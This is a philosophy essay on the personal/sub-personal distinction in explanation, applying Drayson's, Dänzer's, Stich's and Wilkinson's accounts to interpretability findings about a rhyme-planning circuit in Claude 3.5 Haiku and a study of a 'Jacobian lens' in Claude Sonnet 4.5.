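Even if we can say that part of the visual system "finds edges", saying so might not explain anything. Ryle worried that if we explain intelligent acts by inner intelligent acts, we must explain the inner ones by further ones, and so on for ever. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner was very suspicious of psychological words in vertical explanations for similar reasons. The mistake is usually called the *homunculus fallacy*, after the little man who is supposed to watch images inside the head. Drayson notes that this charge is against the explanation, and would remain even if everyone agreed that the words apply to parts of the brain.

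Attneave's *In Defense of Homunculi* (1961) answered it. *Homunculus strides again* (Nizami, 2015) quotes him as saying that we fall into a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If some of the work happens outside the homunculus, it has less to do. Attneave even allowed a series of nested homunculi, provided each has some functions that the next smaller one lacks.

This condition ensures that the series of homunculi ends. Suppose that seeing depth involves ten functions. If the outermost homunculus performs all ten, and each one inside it performs at least one fewer, there can be at most ten homunculi. But a theorist could still take away the arithmetic, the matching and the finding of edges, and leave a last homunculus who looks at the result and simply sees it. The theorist would then have explained nine functions but not the one we were asking about. Lycan's summary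 of Attneave's idea, which Drayson quotes, rules this out by requiring the homunculi to be a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the person. Dennett's committee met the same requirement, and had machines at the lowest level.

Nizami rejects all this. He thinks Attneave gets rid of the regress by ignoring it and Dennett's committee is a variant of the same idea. He also says he could prove the nested scheme to be "nonsense", but has no room for the proof. He is right that Attneave's proposal is only a few sentences long and gives little detail. But in the case of depth, we can follow the analysis until it ends with no little man left over, and we don't need a general guarantee that every analysis ends. The objection does apply to a theory that stops at "the central executive decides".

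Balderas Rosas describes a related difficulty. At some point in any such analysis, the theorist must switch from psychological words to purely mechanical ones, or the regress returns. But if the two sets of words stand for two sorts of thing, one mental and one physical, the switch leaves the connection between them unexplained. She answers that the switch is legitimate as long as both sets of words describe the same sort of thing. For example, "finds the edge" and "fires when this patch is brighter than the next" can then describe the same cell at work.

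Explaining a language model can't lead to an endless regress, because the model does everything by elementary operations on numbers. But we don't know in advance whether "selects a rhyme word" and "builds the line towards it" are the right capacities to put between those operations and the finished rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues support their analysis of Haiku with experiments in which they suppressed the "rabbit" features. It gets no further support from ending in arithmetic, because an analysis of Gemma-2-2B would end there too, and Gemma seems to have improvised its rhyme.

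### Why two explanations do not give us two classes of state

Drayson argues that the distinction between personal and sub-personal explanations doesn't imply that each kind of explanation has its own set of states. People who draw the distinction often speak of personal and sub-personal states as if it did.

A personal explanation may cite a belief, as in "She believes that the surgery is open." Helen Steward thinks that everyday psychology is usually committed only to abstract entities, not to unobservable concrete ones, so this sentence need not refer to something inside the woman, though it seems to. Timothy Williamson makes a similar point when he writes, "Subjects are in mental states, not vice versa." On this view, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a proposition, much as a woman who weighs sixty kilos stands in a relation to the number sixty, which isn't inside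 her. If belief is like this, the woman in our example may have rung because she believed that the surgery was open, although no single item in her brain is the belief. Her brain must presumably still be in a suitable condition, just as her body must contain enough matter for her to weigh what she does.

Other philosophers think that the relation between a person and a proposition depends on an inner representation with the same content, so they would expect to find one in the brain for each belief. Both camps can agree that she rang because of what she believed, while disagreeing about what makes this true.

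The same holds for sub-personal explanations. John Bickle treats them as tools that help neuroscientists decide where in the brain to look. They then "fall away", and for him the real explanations are neurobiological and mention no mental states. Someone who takes sub-personal explanations more literally is committed to components, but not yet to particular states of those components. For example, a functional analysis can include a component that finds edges without specifying the states it passes through. Theorists usually add these states by describing the component as a computer that works on representations, but this doesn't settle how the representations relate to what the person believes.

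Drayson points out in her 2014 survey that functional analysis doesn't even favour *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief because of the job it does. Someone who thinks each kind of mental state is a kind of neurological state could use the same analysis to find out which kind it is.

If beliefs are identical to functional or computational states, as Lycan and Fodor think, then personal and sub-personal explanations can refer to the same state, and it makes no sense to ask which kind of state it is. Drayson finds it troubling that people who hold this view still talk about personal and sub-personal states. She thinks they usually mean Stich's distinction between inner states that correspond to our beliefs and inner states that correspond to nothing in everyday psychology, such as those used to detect edges.

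Drayson's argument shows that we can't infer two classes of state from two kinds of explanation, because someone can give both kinds of explanation and hold any of these views about states. It doesn't show that there is only one class. McDowell and Hornsby can accept that the argument is valid and still hold something close to the view that beliefs belong to people, computations belong to brains, and no state is both.

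### The rhyme circuit as a vertical explanation

Haiku can write a second line that rhymes with the first and makes sense. Statement 2, that the circuit selects a rhyme word and builds the line towards it, can be part of a vertical explanation of this capacity. We can explain each step in the circuit further, until we reach numbers and weights. We can fairly call a component that does this a "planner", for the same reason that we can fairly say the phonological loop "rehearses".

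The trace of a single line also shows how earlier events led to a later one, so it could equally serve as a horizontal explanation of why the model wrote "like". To use it to explain a capacity, we have to assume that Haiku exercises that capacity the same way on other occasions. That assumption may be false for the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words. If Haiku writes those poems differently, the circuit only partly explains the capacity.

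We can't infer that a whole system plans from the fact that we call one of its components a planner. In the analysis of depth, the person sees depth and none of her parts do. With the couplet, we are tempted to reason in the other direction, from a component that we are happy to call a planner to the claim that the model plans. But a company can have a planning department and no plan, perhaps because the directors ignore what the department produces. Haiku's circuit does have a large effect on what the model writes. We might decide that this is enough for the model to have a plan, but we would be relying on a view about what it takes for a whole to have a plan, and the analysis doesn't include such a view.

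The views about belief that Drayson discusses have different implications for statement 3. If we extend Steward's view to plans, then for the model to plan the line would be for it to stand in a certain relation to a possible outcome, a line that ends in "rabbit". The circuit might help to make this true, but neither the circuit nor any part of it would be the plan. On a view like Bickle's, "selects" is a temporary label that helps researchers find the operations that matter, and they no longer need it once they have found them. Whether the model plans would remain an open question. If plans are identical with computational states, as Fodor thinks beliefs are, the activity of the "rabbit" features might be part of the plan, provided it plays whatever role makes a state a plan.

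People who hold these views can all agree about which features were active, what happened when the researchers suppressed them, and how the model writes its couplets. They disagree about a metaphysical premise, which does not follow from the distinction between two kinds of explanation. So discovering the circuit does not by itself establish that the model plans. A sub-personal explanation does not rule out a plan either, because on some of these views it describes the very thing we call a plan.

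A vertical explanation also requires the components to be parts of the thing whose capacity is being explained. The circuit is part of the network as it works on a particular text, so it can help explain what the network can do. It is less clearly part of the Assistant, the character to whom statement 4 ascribes an intention. When a novelist chooses a butler's last word, she uses cells in her brain. Those cells are parts of her, not of the butler, so they don't belong in a vertical explanation of his wit. If the network writes the Assistant as a novelist writes a butler, the circuit explains how the network can write the Assistant's verse, but it doesn't explain any capacity of the Assistant. If the Assistant instead runs on the network as a program runs on an operating system, the circuit might be part of the Assistant, but researchers would have to show that it belongs to this program and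 not to machinery that every character shares.

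## Statements rather than explanations: Dänzer's account and a pragmatist alternative

Drayson calls a psychological explanation personal if it traces an event to earlier events, and sub-personal if it explains a capacity by its components. The philosopher Lars Dänzer agrees with her that the distinction concerns how we describe and explain things. But in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, he thinks we should classify single statements first, and then classify each explanation by the statements it contains. His account is easy to try out on the couplet because we already have four statements to sort.

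Dänzer wants a definition of "personal" and "sub-personal" that is clear, simple, useful to theorists, and close to how Dennett and his nearest successors used the terms. He doesn't claim to have discovered what the terms really mean, and he admits that other definitions might do as well, as long as people say which one they are using.

### A distinction with no theory of mind built in

Before defining anything, Dänzer makes two choices. First, he applies the distinction to representations, such as descriptions and theories, rather than to the states and events they describe. One of his reasons, which comes from Drayson, is that if beliefs turn out to be computational states in the brain, applying the distinction to states would classify beliefs as both personal and sub-personal.

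Dänzer's second choice is to keep contested theories of mind out of the distinction. Dänzer calls such a version "thin" and a theory-laden version "thick". In a textbook, the claim that everyday psychology operates at the personal level and computational psychology at the sub-personal level usually means only that the first is about people and the second is about what goes on inside them. When Hornsby or McDowell makes the claim, it also means that everyday psychology cannot be reduced to computational psychology. A reader who misses the difference may accept the thick version as a truism and only later find that it commits her to this further view.

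If we build a theory into the distinction, anyone who rejects the theory has to reject the distinction too. Suppose we define a personal explanation as one that appeals to norms of reason. Fodor has a different view of everyday explanation, so he couldn't agree that "she rang because she wanted to move her appointment" is a personal explanation. With a neutral definition, he and Hornsby can agree that it is one and then argue about the norms. Hornsby can still claim that personal-level statements are irreducible, but she would have to defend that claim instead of getting it from the definition.

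We need a neutral version of the distinction to state the interface problem, though Hornsby would object that the distinction is no use without its doctrine. Autonomists and their opponents can only disagree about how the two kinds of explanation are related if they pick out the two kinds in the same way.

A definition could also be theory-laden by assuming that only whole people can believe, infer or decide. Dennett's scorn for the inner committee in 1969 suggests that he assumed this. Dänzer thinks he probably didn't build it into the distinction, because by 1978 he had accepted the committee and gave no sign that he now meant something different by "sub-personal". This is reasonable evidence, though people sometimes change what they mean by a word without noticing. The assumption would be unhelpful for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it would make "the circuit selects a rhyme word" a mistake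 by definition, whatever the experiments showed.

### Bats, hearers and the word "like"

Dänzer has two counterexamples to Drayson's pairing of personal with horizontal explanation and sub-personal with vertical. In the first, Paul can reliably tell when an animal is a flying mammal because he knows what a bat looks like and that no other mammal flies. This is surely a personal explanation, since it explains something about Paul by what he knows. But it doesn't seem to be horizontal, because Paul's knowledge isn't an event that came before his ability. He has the two at the same time. Nor is it vertical, because it doesn't mention any part of Paul.

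The second counterexample is relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed to explain how we understand one another. If a guest says "It's chilly in here", her host has to work out what she said and perhaps that she would like the window closed. According to the theory, he does this through processes in several more or less specialised mental systems, some of which analyse speech while others infer what people are thinking. Each process leads to the next, so the explanation is horizontal. It is also entirely about what happens inside the host, so it should be sub-personal. But on Drayson's account it is neither personal nor sub-personal, and Dänzer says that much of cognitive science has this form.

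The trace of a single line from Haiku explains why the model wrote "like" on one occasion by citing earlier events, so it is a horizontal explanation, but all of those events are inside the network. If citing earlier events were enough to make an explanation personal, the researchers would have given a personal explanation just by tracing causes among features. Drayson avoids this absurd result by also requiring a personal explanation to ascribe psychological predicates to the whole system, but her scheme then has no place for the trace.

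Drayson could reply that a sequence of inner events often belongs to a larger vertical explanation, because a functional analysis has to describe what each component does and in what order. Relevance theory could then be a vertical explanation of the host's capacity to understand his guests. This is a good reply if we want to know about the capacity, but it doesn't help explain why he misunderstood this guest this evening, or why Haiku wrote "like" in this line.

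She might also treat Paul's case as a functional analysis, in which his ability to identify flying mammals breaks down into knowing which animals they are and knowing what those animals look like. But it is Paul who knows these things, rather than any part of him, so to classify the explanation as vertical, she would have to allow vertical explanations that cite no components. She could instead say that the explanation is short for an account of how Paul learned about bats, which would make it horizontal. Dänzer accepts that we could argue about how to read the example, but he thinks we can tell that the explanation is personal without settling that question.

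A third reply is that the pairing holds only typically. *The myth of cognitive agency* makes this hedge for sub-personal explanations. None of the counterexamples refutes a claim about what is typical, but such a claim can't define the two kinds, because we must be able to tell them apart before we can ask what is typical of each. Drayson does have another way to tell them apart, since she says that the distinction also lets us separate ascribing a psychological predicate to a whole person from ascribing the same predicate to a part. I think this is her best reply, but it draws the distinction by classifying single statements, which is what Dänzer recommends.

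On his view, an explanation is personal if both what it explains and what it cites are at the personal level, and sub-personal if both are at the sub-personal level. This leaves room for mixed explanations, so there are four combinations. The woman who rang her dentist can illustrate all of them:

| | Cites what she thinks, wants or feels | Cites her parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains something she does or undergoes** | She rings the surgery because she wants to move her appointment. | She forgets the number because her phonological loop is damaged. |
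| **Explains something in her parts** | Her loop is repeating the digits because she decided to keep them in mind. | The digits fade because her loop has stopped repeating them. |

The trace of "like" belongs in the right-hand column because it cites features. To choose a row, we would have to know whether the model wrote "like" intentionally or whether the word was merely an output of the network. So we can't fully classify even this explanation without a view about the statements it contains.

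### Five attempts at a definition

Dänzer reaches his definition by explaining what is wrong with four others. The simplest counts a statement as personal if it uses mental language and sub-personal if it uses the language of science. The claim that someone's central executive decides what is relevant is a counterexample. It uses the mental word "decides", but it is about a component of the person and is a standard example of sub-personal psychology.

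The obvious repair, which Dänzer takes from Drayson, is to call a statement personal if it ascribes a psychological predicate to a whole person and sub-personal if it ascribes one to a part. Statements that ascribe such predicates to the central executive then count as sub-personal, as they should. But a statement that certain cells in the visual cortex are firing contains no psychological predicate, so it would not count as sub-personal. Dennett introduced the sub-personal level as the level "of brains and events in the nervous system", and most later writers also include plain neuroscience. Drayson leaves it out because she is interested in two kinds of psychology. Dänzer replies that we can call her sub-personal kind "sub-personal psychology" and keep the broader term for everything else.

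We can't define a sub-personal statement as one that ascribes a predicate, psychological or not, to a part of a person, because a sentence about the whole person can also describe his insides. "Paul is in a certain neural state" has Paul as its subject, but it is clearly sub-personal. Other statements have neither a person nor a part of one as their subject. One of Dänzer's examples is the claim that a belief about the lack of beer in the fridge made Paul want revenge, where the subject is the belief. Dänzer concludes that the grammar of these statements is too varied for any definition in terms of subject and predicate.

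His fourth attempt classifies statements by subject matter instead. A statement is personal if it is about the mental events or intentional actions of a person, and sub-personal if it is about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Event" here includes states and processes, and for "mental" he relies on the examples in any introductory textbook, such as sensations, beliefs, emotions and decisions. The beer and the neural state no longer cause difficulty. A statement can also be partly personal and partly sub-personal, which is the right result for the claim that an internal representation realises Paul's belief that snow is white.

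Another advantage is that statements can be about things that don't exist, such as Pegasus. Philosophers who deny that anyone has beliefs can still agree that "Paul believes that snow is white" is a personal-level statement, while holding that it is false.

This version fails only because Dänzer wants the distinction to be neutral. Compare these two statements:

- Paul believes that snow is white.
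- Some internal state of Paul has the content that snow is white and plays the role of a belief.

We would like to classify the first statement as personal and the second as sub-personal. But some functionalists hold that the two mean the same thing, so each is about both Paul's mental states and his internal organisation. If they are right, each statement is both personal and sub-personal. We would have to refute these functionalists before we could use the definition as intended.

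Dänzer's solution is to ask what a statement is *transparently* about. A statement is transparently about a subject if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the concept of that subject. By this standard, "The glass is full of water" is transparently about water, but not about H₂O, since people understood such sentences perfectly well before anyone knew any chemistry. This gives the final definition:

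- A statement is *personal* if it is transparently about the mental events or intentional actions of a person.
- A statement is *sub-personal* if it is transparently about the parts or internal organisation of a person.

Functionalists may be right that a statement about Paul's belief is really about his internal organisation, but they can't say this is obvious, because Hornsby and McDowell understand the statement and deny that it is about his internal organisation. So the statement is personal and not sub-personal, whether or not functionalism is true.

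### A torn muscle and what is obvious

Dänzer considers the objection that his definition is too broad. It counts "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as sub-personal because the statement is transparently about one of Paul's parts, though the injury seems to have nothing to do with his mind. We could restrict the definition to parts that matter for having a mind. But Paul could lose almost any single neuron as easily as the muscle and still have a mind, so the restriction might exclude some statements about the brain. And philosophers who think that the body helps to constitute thought may not agree that the muscle is irrelevant. Dänzer prefers to count the statement as sub-personal, and points out that nobody had a settled view about such cases.

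This seems right to me, but on this view, calling a statement sub-personal doesn't imply that the part it describes has anything to do with thinking or planning. For example, "The network has a component that detects closing brackets" is as sub-personal as any statement about the rhyme circuit.

Another objection is that people disagree about what is obvious. Experimental philosophers, who survey people's judgements about philosophical examples, have found more variation than philosophers had expected. Dänzer replies that a judgement about subject matter has two steps, and that neither should produce much disagreement. First, we identify the subject from the sentence. "Paul's visual module computes a sketch of his surroundings" is about Paul's visual module, and someone could tell this without knowing what a module is. Then we decide whether that subject is mental or a part. This step requires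 understanding the word, but someone who thinks that a visual module is a skin condition doesn't understand the statement.

The word "mental" is harder to define. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that all mental states are conscious, which implies that the beliefs we hold while thinking of something else are not mental. He would deny that "Paul believes that snow is white" is about a mental state if Paul is asleep. Dänzer suggests that Strawson would presumably also deny that the statement is personal, or that Strawson may be proposing a new concept of the mental. But to avoid a quarrel over the word, Dänzer prefers to stipulate that a state counts as mental if it is on the textbook list or is sufficiently like the states that are.

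This stipulation raises few problems for human beings, because everyone agrees about the usual uses of "believe" and "intend" and the dispute is only about how to classify them. With machines, it is less clear that everyone uses the words in the same way, and "sufficiently like" doesn't settle the cases people disagree about.

### Sorting the four statements

Dänzer writes about persons and says the distinction doesn't apply to statements outside that domain. To use it here, we have to replace "person" with "agent or system", as cognitive scientists often do. With that change, three of the statements about the couplet are fairly easy to classify.

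Statement 1, that the "rabbit" feature is active at the end of the first line, is sub-personal. A feature is by definition something in a network's internal activity, so anyone who understands the word "feature" knows that the statement is about what happens inside the model.

Statement 2, that the circuit selects a rhyme word and builds the line towards it, is also sub-personal. It is plainly about a circuit. It is not obvious that it is also about something the whole model does in its mind, since many people who understand the statement would deny this. A definition based on vocabulary would instead make the statement personal, because "selects" sounds mental.

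Statement 4, that Claude intends to end the line with "rabbit", is personal because intentions belong with the volitions and decisions on the textbook list. People who are certain that Claude has no intentions can still agree with this classification, and we don't need to know whether "Claude" names the network or the Assistant character. "Hamlet intends to kill the king" is about an intention, even though Hamlet doesn't exist.

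Statement 3, that the model plans the line, is harder because "plans" has an ordinary use and a technical one. In the ordinary sense, as in "she plans to leave at six", the statement is transparently about an intention, or something very like one, and is therefore personal. But people who build chess programs or robots have long used "planning" for a procedure that works out a series of steps in advance. Hanna and Ameisen define it more narrowly, in terms of an internal representation that causes both a later word and the words that lead up to it. Anyone who understands "plans" in their sense knows that it describes the model's internal organisation, so the statement is sub-personal. It is still sub-personal even though its grammatical subject is the whole model, just as "Paul is in a certain neural state" is sub-personal even though its subject is Paul.

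The sentence "The model plans the line" can express two statements. A reader may understand both and still not know which one the speaker means, and so can't say what the statement is obviously about. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has some half-mental property between a mechanism and an intention. We need to ask the speaker which statement she is making.

This also helps with the two technical words that we modelled on Dennett's treatment of awareness, because Dänzer's definition goes by the criteria for using such words rather than by their grammatical subject. "Haiku plans₂" means that Haiku has a planning mechanism, so the statement is sub-personal by Dänzer's test, even though its subject is the whole model. "Haiku plans₁" adds that what the mechanism represents is available for the model's reports. This is still a statement about how the parts connect, so it is sub-personal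 too.

### Why the sorting doesn't tell us what follows from what

Even if statement 2 is sub-personal and statement 4 is personal, Dänzer's definition allows the first to entail the second. The definition classifies statements by what is obvious about them, and an entailment need not be obvious. For example, the statement that Paul has an internal state playing the role of a belief is sub-personal, and the statement that he believes that snow is white is personal. Functionalists hold that the first entails the second, and Hornsby denies it. Dänzer designed the classification to be the same whoever is right.

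So when someone objects that the rhyme circuit is "only sub-personal", we can agree with the classification and ask for an argument. Someone who claims that the model has plans needs an argument too. She might say that having a plan consists in having a circuit that works like this one. This bridging premise would be partly personal and partly sub-personal, because it mentions both plans and circuits. Dänzer's definition is useful because it makes such premises easy to find. If an argument starts from features and concludes that the model has an intention, we can look for the step where the subject changes and ask what supports it.

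The ambiguity of "plans" can hide this step. In the technical sense, statement 2 nearly entails statement 3, but statement 3 is then sub-personal. An argument is invalid if it uses the technical sense to reach statement 3 and the ordinary sense to get from there to statement 4.

Two statements on the same level need not entail each other either. Even if "the model plans the line" is a personal-level statement, it doesn't follow that Claude intends anything, because the model and Claude may be different subjects.

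Dänzer says his distinction has a modest theoretical role. It highlights that everyday psychology and cognitive science are overtly about different things, which leads us to ask how they are related. He thinks that showing the distinction matters more than this requires defending some substantive claim about the mind, and that showing it doesn't would require refuting all such claims. He therefore distrusts quick arguments on either side.

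### Asking how and asking why

Another way to draw the distinction is by the questions people want answered. Sam Wilkinson and Marko Jurjako propose a pragmatist account of the distinction in *The personal and the subpersonal* (2025). Wilkinson had applied a pragmatic view of explanation to it in *Levels and kinds of explanation* (2014), with examples from neuropsychiatry.

He contrasts this view with two others. On Carl Hempel's view, an explanation is a valid argument whose conclusion describes the thing explained. On a second view, events themselves explain other events by causing them, as a fire explains the smoke. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a good answer to a question somebody asks. It has to address what she wants to know in terms she can understand. It also has to be accurate, which is a separate requirement because a false story can be completely satisfying.

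One event can prompt many questions, and the facts determine which of them have answers. In Wilkinson's example, someone might ask which bad decision led to a plane crash. If the weather was so extreme that even the best pilot in the world would have crashed, no bad decision led to the crash, and this is the wrong question. If the pilot was a terrorist who crashed on purpose, it would be equally wrong to ask how the engines failed.

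Wilkinson distinguishes three questions we might ask about what people do. We ask "How come?" when we want a cause, and the answer doesn't need much detail, as when we say that a man got cancer because he smoked. We ask "How?" when we want the mechanism, which here includes the damage tobacco smoke does to genetic material. Wilkinson treats both answers as explanations of the same kind, and they are sub-personal when they concern what goes on in a person. We can ask "Why?" when we want either of these, but also when we want a reason. If a student raises her hand and we ask her why, "I wanted to ask a question" is a good answer. A full account of her nerves and muscles wouldn't answer our question. For Wilkinson, a personal explanation is an answer to a request for a reason.

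He therefore disagrees with people who treat the personal level as the top layer in a series of increasingly abstract descriptions, as Dennett sometimes seems to do. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order, but who don't see that many other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says they miss a real pattern. Wilkinson observes that even here, the point of talking about beliefs and desires is to predict behavior at a suitable level of detail. When we ask the student why she raised her hand, we want to know what she hoped to achieve, and he thinks this is a different kind of interest from wanting to predict her movements.

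If he is right, we can't criticise an answer to one question for failing to answer another. Jurjako (2025), in *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, makes a similar criticism of the psychologists Murayama and Jach, who claim that explanations in terms of very general motives face a "black-box" problem. Jurjako replies that they haven't clearly separated personal from sub-personal explanations. A person's motive might be a good answer to why she did something, even if it explains nothing about how her brain works.

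Unlike Dänzer's account, the pragmatic account covers what we want from a personal explanation as well as what it is about. But it is less suitable as a definition. Wilkinson says that personal explanations don't work by giving us a causal or predictive understanding of the situation. Most philosophers who follow Davidson would disagree, so a definition that included this claim would be theory-laden.

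It would also be too narrow. Paul's ability to identify flying mammals is not something he does for a reason, so explaining it by what he knows does not give his reasons for anything. Nor do we give a man's reasons when we say that he failed to ring his dentist because he forgot the number. Yet both explanations are about the whole person and what he knows or remembers, and it would be odd to deny that they are personal. A pragmatist could allow further personal-level questions, such as what someone knew or felt at the time, but she would then need to say what these questions have in common. The natural answer is that they are all about the person's mental life, as in Dänzer's definition.

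### Which questions can we ask about the couplet?

We can ask all three of Wilkinson's questions about the word "like" in Haiku's second line. If we ask how come the model wrote it, the answer is that the "rabbit" features were active at the line break. If we ask how this led to "like", Lindsey and colleagues can describe the route through the features for comparisons. If we ask why, in the sense that asks for a reason, the answer might be that a comparison lets the line end with "rabbit".

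This last answer is satisfying, but it may not give the model's reason. In another of Wilkinson's examples, we ask why there is a stop sign at the end of a road, and the answer is that traffic on the main road is fast. That is a reason for having a sign there, and we can give it without ascribing it to any particular person. Similarly, a reader can say what "like" does in the line of verse without knowing who or what wrote it.

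Such reasons can mislead, as Gemma-2-2B's line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" shows. A reader could easily say that "crunchy" is there to connect the carrot with the habit. That may be a good account of how the line works as verse, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that the model was preparing for "habit" when it wrote "crunchy". If they are right, asking which ending the model had in mind at that point wrongly assumes that it had one, like asking which decision caused the crash when only the weather was to blame.

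Mechanistic research can therefore show that some questions about a model's reasons have no answer, but it is much harder to say when it could show that such a question has one. Wilkinson gives the example of a man with a nervous tic. We can't ask for his reason for twitching, and it would be wrong to call the twitch irrational, because he has no reason for it, good or bad. If the man winks at a friend instead, we can ask why. The tic and the wink both have causes and mechanisms that a physiologist could describe in full, so having a mechanism doesn't make it appropriate to ask for a reason. Presumably, the difference is that the wink depends in the right way on what the man wants and believes. To apply this to Haiku, we would have to know whether any of the model's states are wants or beliefs, and what it would mean for the ending of a line to depend on them.

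## Sorting inner states instead of explanations

Knowing which of a man's inner states are his beliefs helps us find out whether his wink depends on what he believes. Drayson sorts explanations and Dänzer sorts statements, but many philosophers use "personal" and "sub-personal" to sort the inner states themselves. In this sense, some of the states inside the woman who rang her dentist belong to her, such as her belief that the surgery is open. Others belong only to her parts, such as the state of her visual system that registers the edge of the appointment card. If inner states do divide like this, researchers who find one inside a language model can ask whether it belongs to the model or only to one of its parts.

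### Stich's two marks of belief

The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a division of this sort in 1978, though he didn't use Dennett's terms. Psychologists often explain what we can do by supposing that we hold information we would never claim to believe. Stich called the states that carry such information *subdoxastic*, meaning "below belief", and thought that beliefs differ from them in two ways. The first is conscious access, which means that we can usually become aware of what we believe and say it if asked. The second is inferential integration, which means that a belief can combine with almost any of our other beliefs to produce new ones. Drayson quotes his conclusion that beliefs "form a consciously accessible, inferentially integrated cognitive subsystem", whereas subdoxastic states are spread over many separate, special-purpose subsystems.

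His examples came from grammar and early vision. Children become competent speakers even though the speech they hear seems too patchy to teach them the rules, so some psychologists suppose that children have stored information about grammar. Suppose that a linguist's own stored grammar contains a certain rule, and that she has published a theory that no language has such a rule. If she believed that the rule existed, she would see that her theory was false. But she can't reason from the stored rule, so she goes on defending the theory even though the rule helps to produce her sentences.

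Early vision is similar. Few of us have beliefs about the equations that describe how the visual system finds edges, and we can't discover those equations by introspection.

A state can be subdoxastic even when the person also believes what it represents. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, uses the example of light. A bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below can produce the same pattern on the retina, and which one we see depends on the visual system representing light as coming from overhead. Most of us also believe that light usually comes from overhead, but the visual system doesn't use this belief. We can go on seeing a bump even when we know we are looking at a hollow. The two states have much the same content, but only one of them is a belief. Stich's marks therefore sort states by what they can do rather than by their content.

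### How "sub-personal" came to mean "subdoxastic"

Drayson's explanation of how Stich's distinction acquired Dennett's labels starts from Fodor's view that beliefs are computational states. On this view, some states near the top of a functional analysis may match beliefs and desires, while those lower down match nothing in everyday psychology. Anyone who accepts this will want names for the two groups, and "personal" and "sub-personal" were already in use.

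Fodor accepted Stich's distinction in 1983 and kept its name. Four years later, he described operations that correspond to nothing that people, "as opposed to their nervous systems", ever do, and said these were what Dennett had called sub-personal. In 2003 Tyler Burge described the sub-personal level as one that introspection can't reach, and gave basic grammar as an example. In 2012 Uriah Kriegel used "sub-personal" for representations in the brain's dorsal pathway, which guides fine hand movements without conscious control. He called those in the ventral pathway, which leads to conscious perception, "potentially personal".

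Drayson concludes that these writers are distinguishing beliefs and similar states from subdoxastic ones, which is not Dennett's distinction. Both of Kriegel's pathways are parts of a person, and the theory that describes them is entirely sub-personal. Burge's description doesn't fit Dennett's distinction either, because an explanation in terms of a person's parts can include states that are open to introspection. As evidence for her conclusion, Drayson observes that philosophers almost always apply "subpersonal" to the states of early vision or grammar, and almost never to computational states that correspond to everyday mental states.

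Calling subdoxastic states "sub-personal" encourages a bad inference. The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, belongs to a sub-personal explanation. If "sub-personal" also means "subdoxastic", we may conclude that the feature can't be part of anything the model thinks. But we can't know this without testing whether the model can report what the feature represents and reason with it. Drayson's distinction doesn't sort states into classes, so it can't replace that test.

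The merger also gives odd results for people. Patients have no conscious access to the unconscious desires that Freud ascribed to them, however much those desires shape their reasoning. Someone who uses Stich's marks to decide what is personal must either deny that these desires are the patient's own or drop the requirement of conscious access.

### Why this reading favours mechanistic evidence

Stich's marks concern what a state can affect, so researchers can test for them by intervening. They can change a state and see whether the system's reports change with it, and whether many different kinds of reasoning use it. An engineer can do this far more precisely in a neural network than a neuroscientist can in a brain. If having the marks is enough to make a state the model's own, mechanistic research could show that the model, and not just a component, is in that state.

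This still requires the bridging premise that whenever an inner state has both marks, the whole system has the corresponding mental state. Hornsby would reject this premise because she doesn't think beliefs are inner states. But it is more useful than most bridging premises because we can test by experiment whether a state meets its conditions, which we couldn't do for a premise about states that are subject to norms of reason.

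The word "conscious" in "conscious access" has two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block called information *access conscious* if it is available for reasoning and for the direct control of speech and action. He called a state *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. In people the two usually occur together, so we can often use a person's report as evidence of either. A machine might have one without the other, and only access is clearly a matter of what a state does.

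### Looking for what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues come close to testing Stich's marks, although their aim was to look for something like the *global workspace*. According to a theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when it enters this workspace, which makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain at once. They studied several of Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

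They started from states that a model is ready to put into words. A small change in activity at one layer slightly changes how likely the model is to write each word, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured this effect at many positions in a thousand texts and took the average. For each layer *ℓ*, this gives a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activity at layer *ℓ* at some position in a text, and h(final) is the activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Combining the matrix with the model's rule for turning final activity into words gives a direction in the layer's activity for every token. The direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely on average to output "spider". Averaging picks out a general readiness to output a word rather than its use in one particular text.

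The researchers call this tool the *Jacobian lens*. It converts the model's activity at a given moment into a ranked list of words. Typically about 25 of its directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call this portion the *J-space*.

To test what the J-space does, the researchers swapped the amounts of activity along two of its directions and changed nothing else. In one experiment, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and the model said "soccer". When they swapped the activity along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, the model said "rugby".

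This result is less impressive than it looks, because the lens finds directions by their effect on what the model says. A representation of rugby found in some other way might have worked equally well. To test this, the researchers derived representations of various concepts from the model's activity in response to questions about them, and divided each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. That 5% disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

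### Reasoning with the same states

The way the lens is built doesn't guarantee that a model reasons with the states the lens finds. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate step made the answer that fit the new step the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

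Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model had identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

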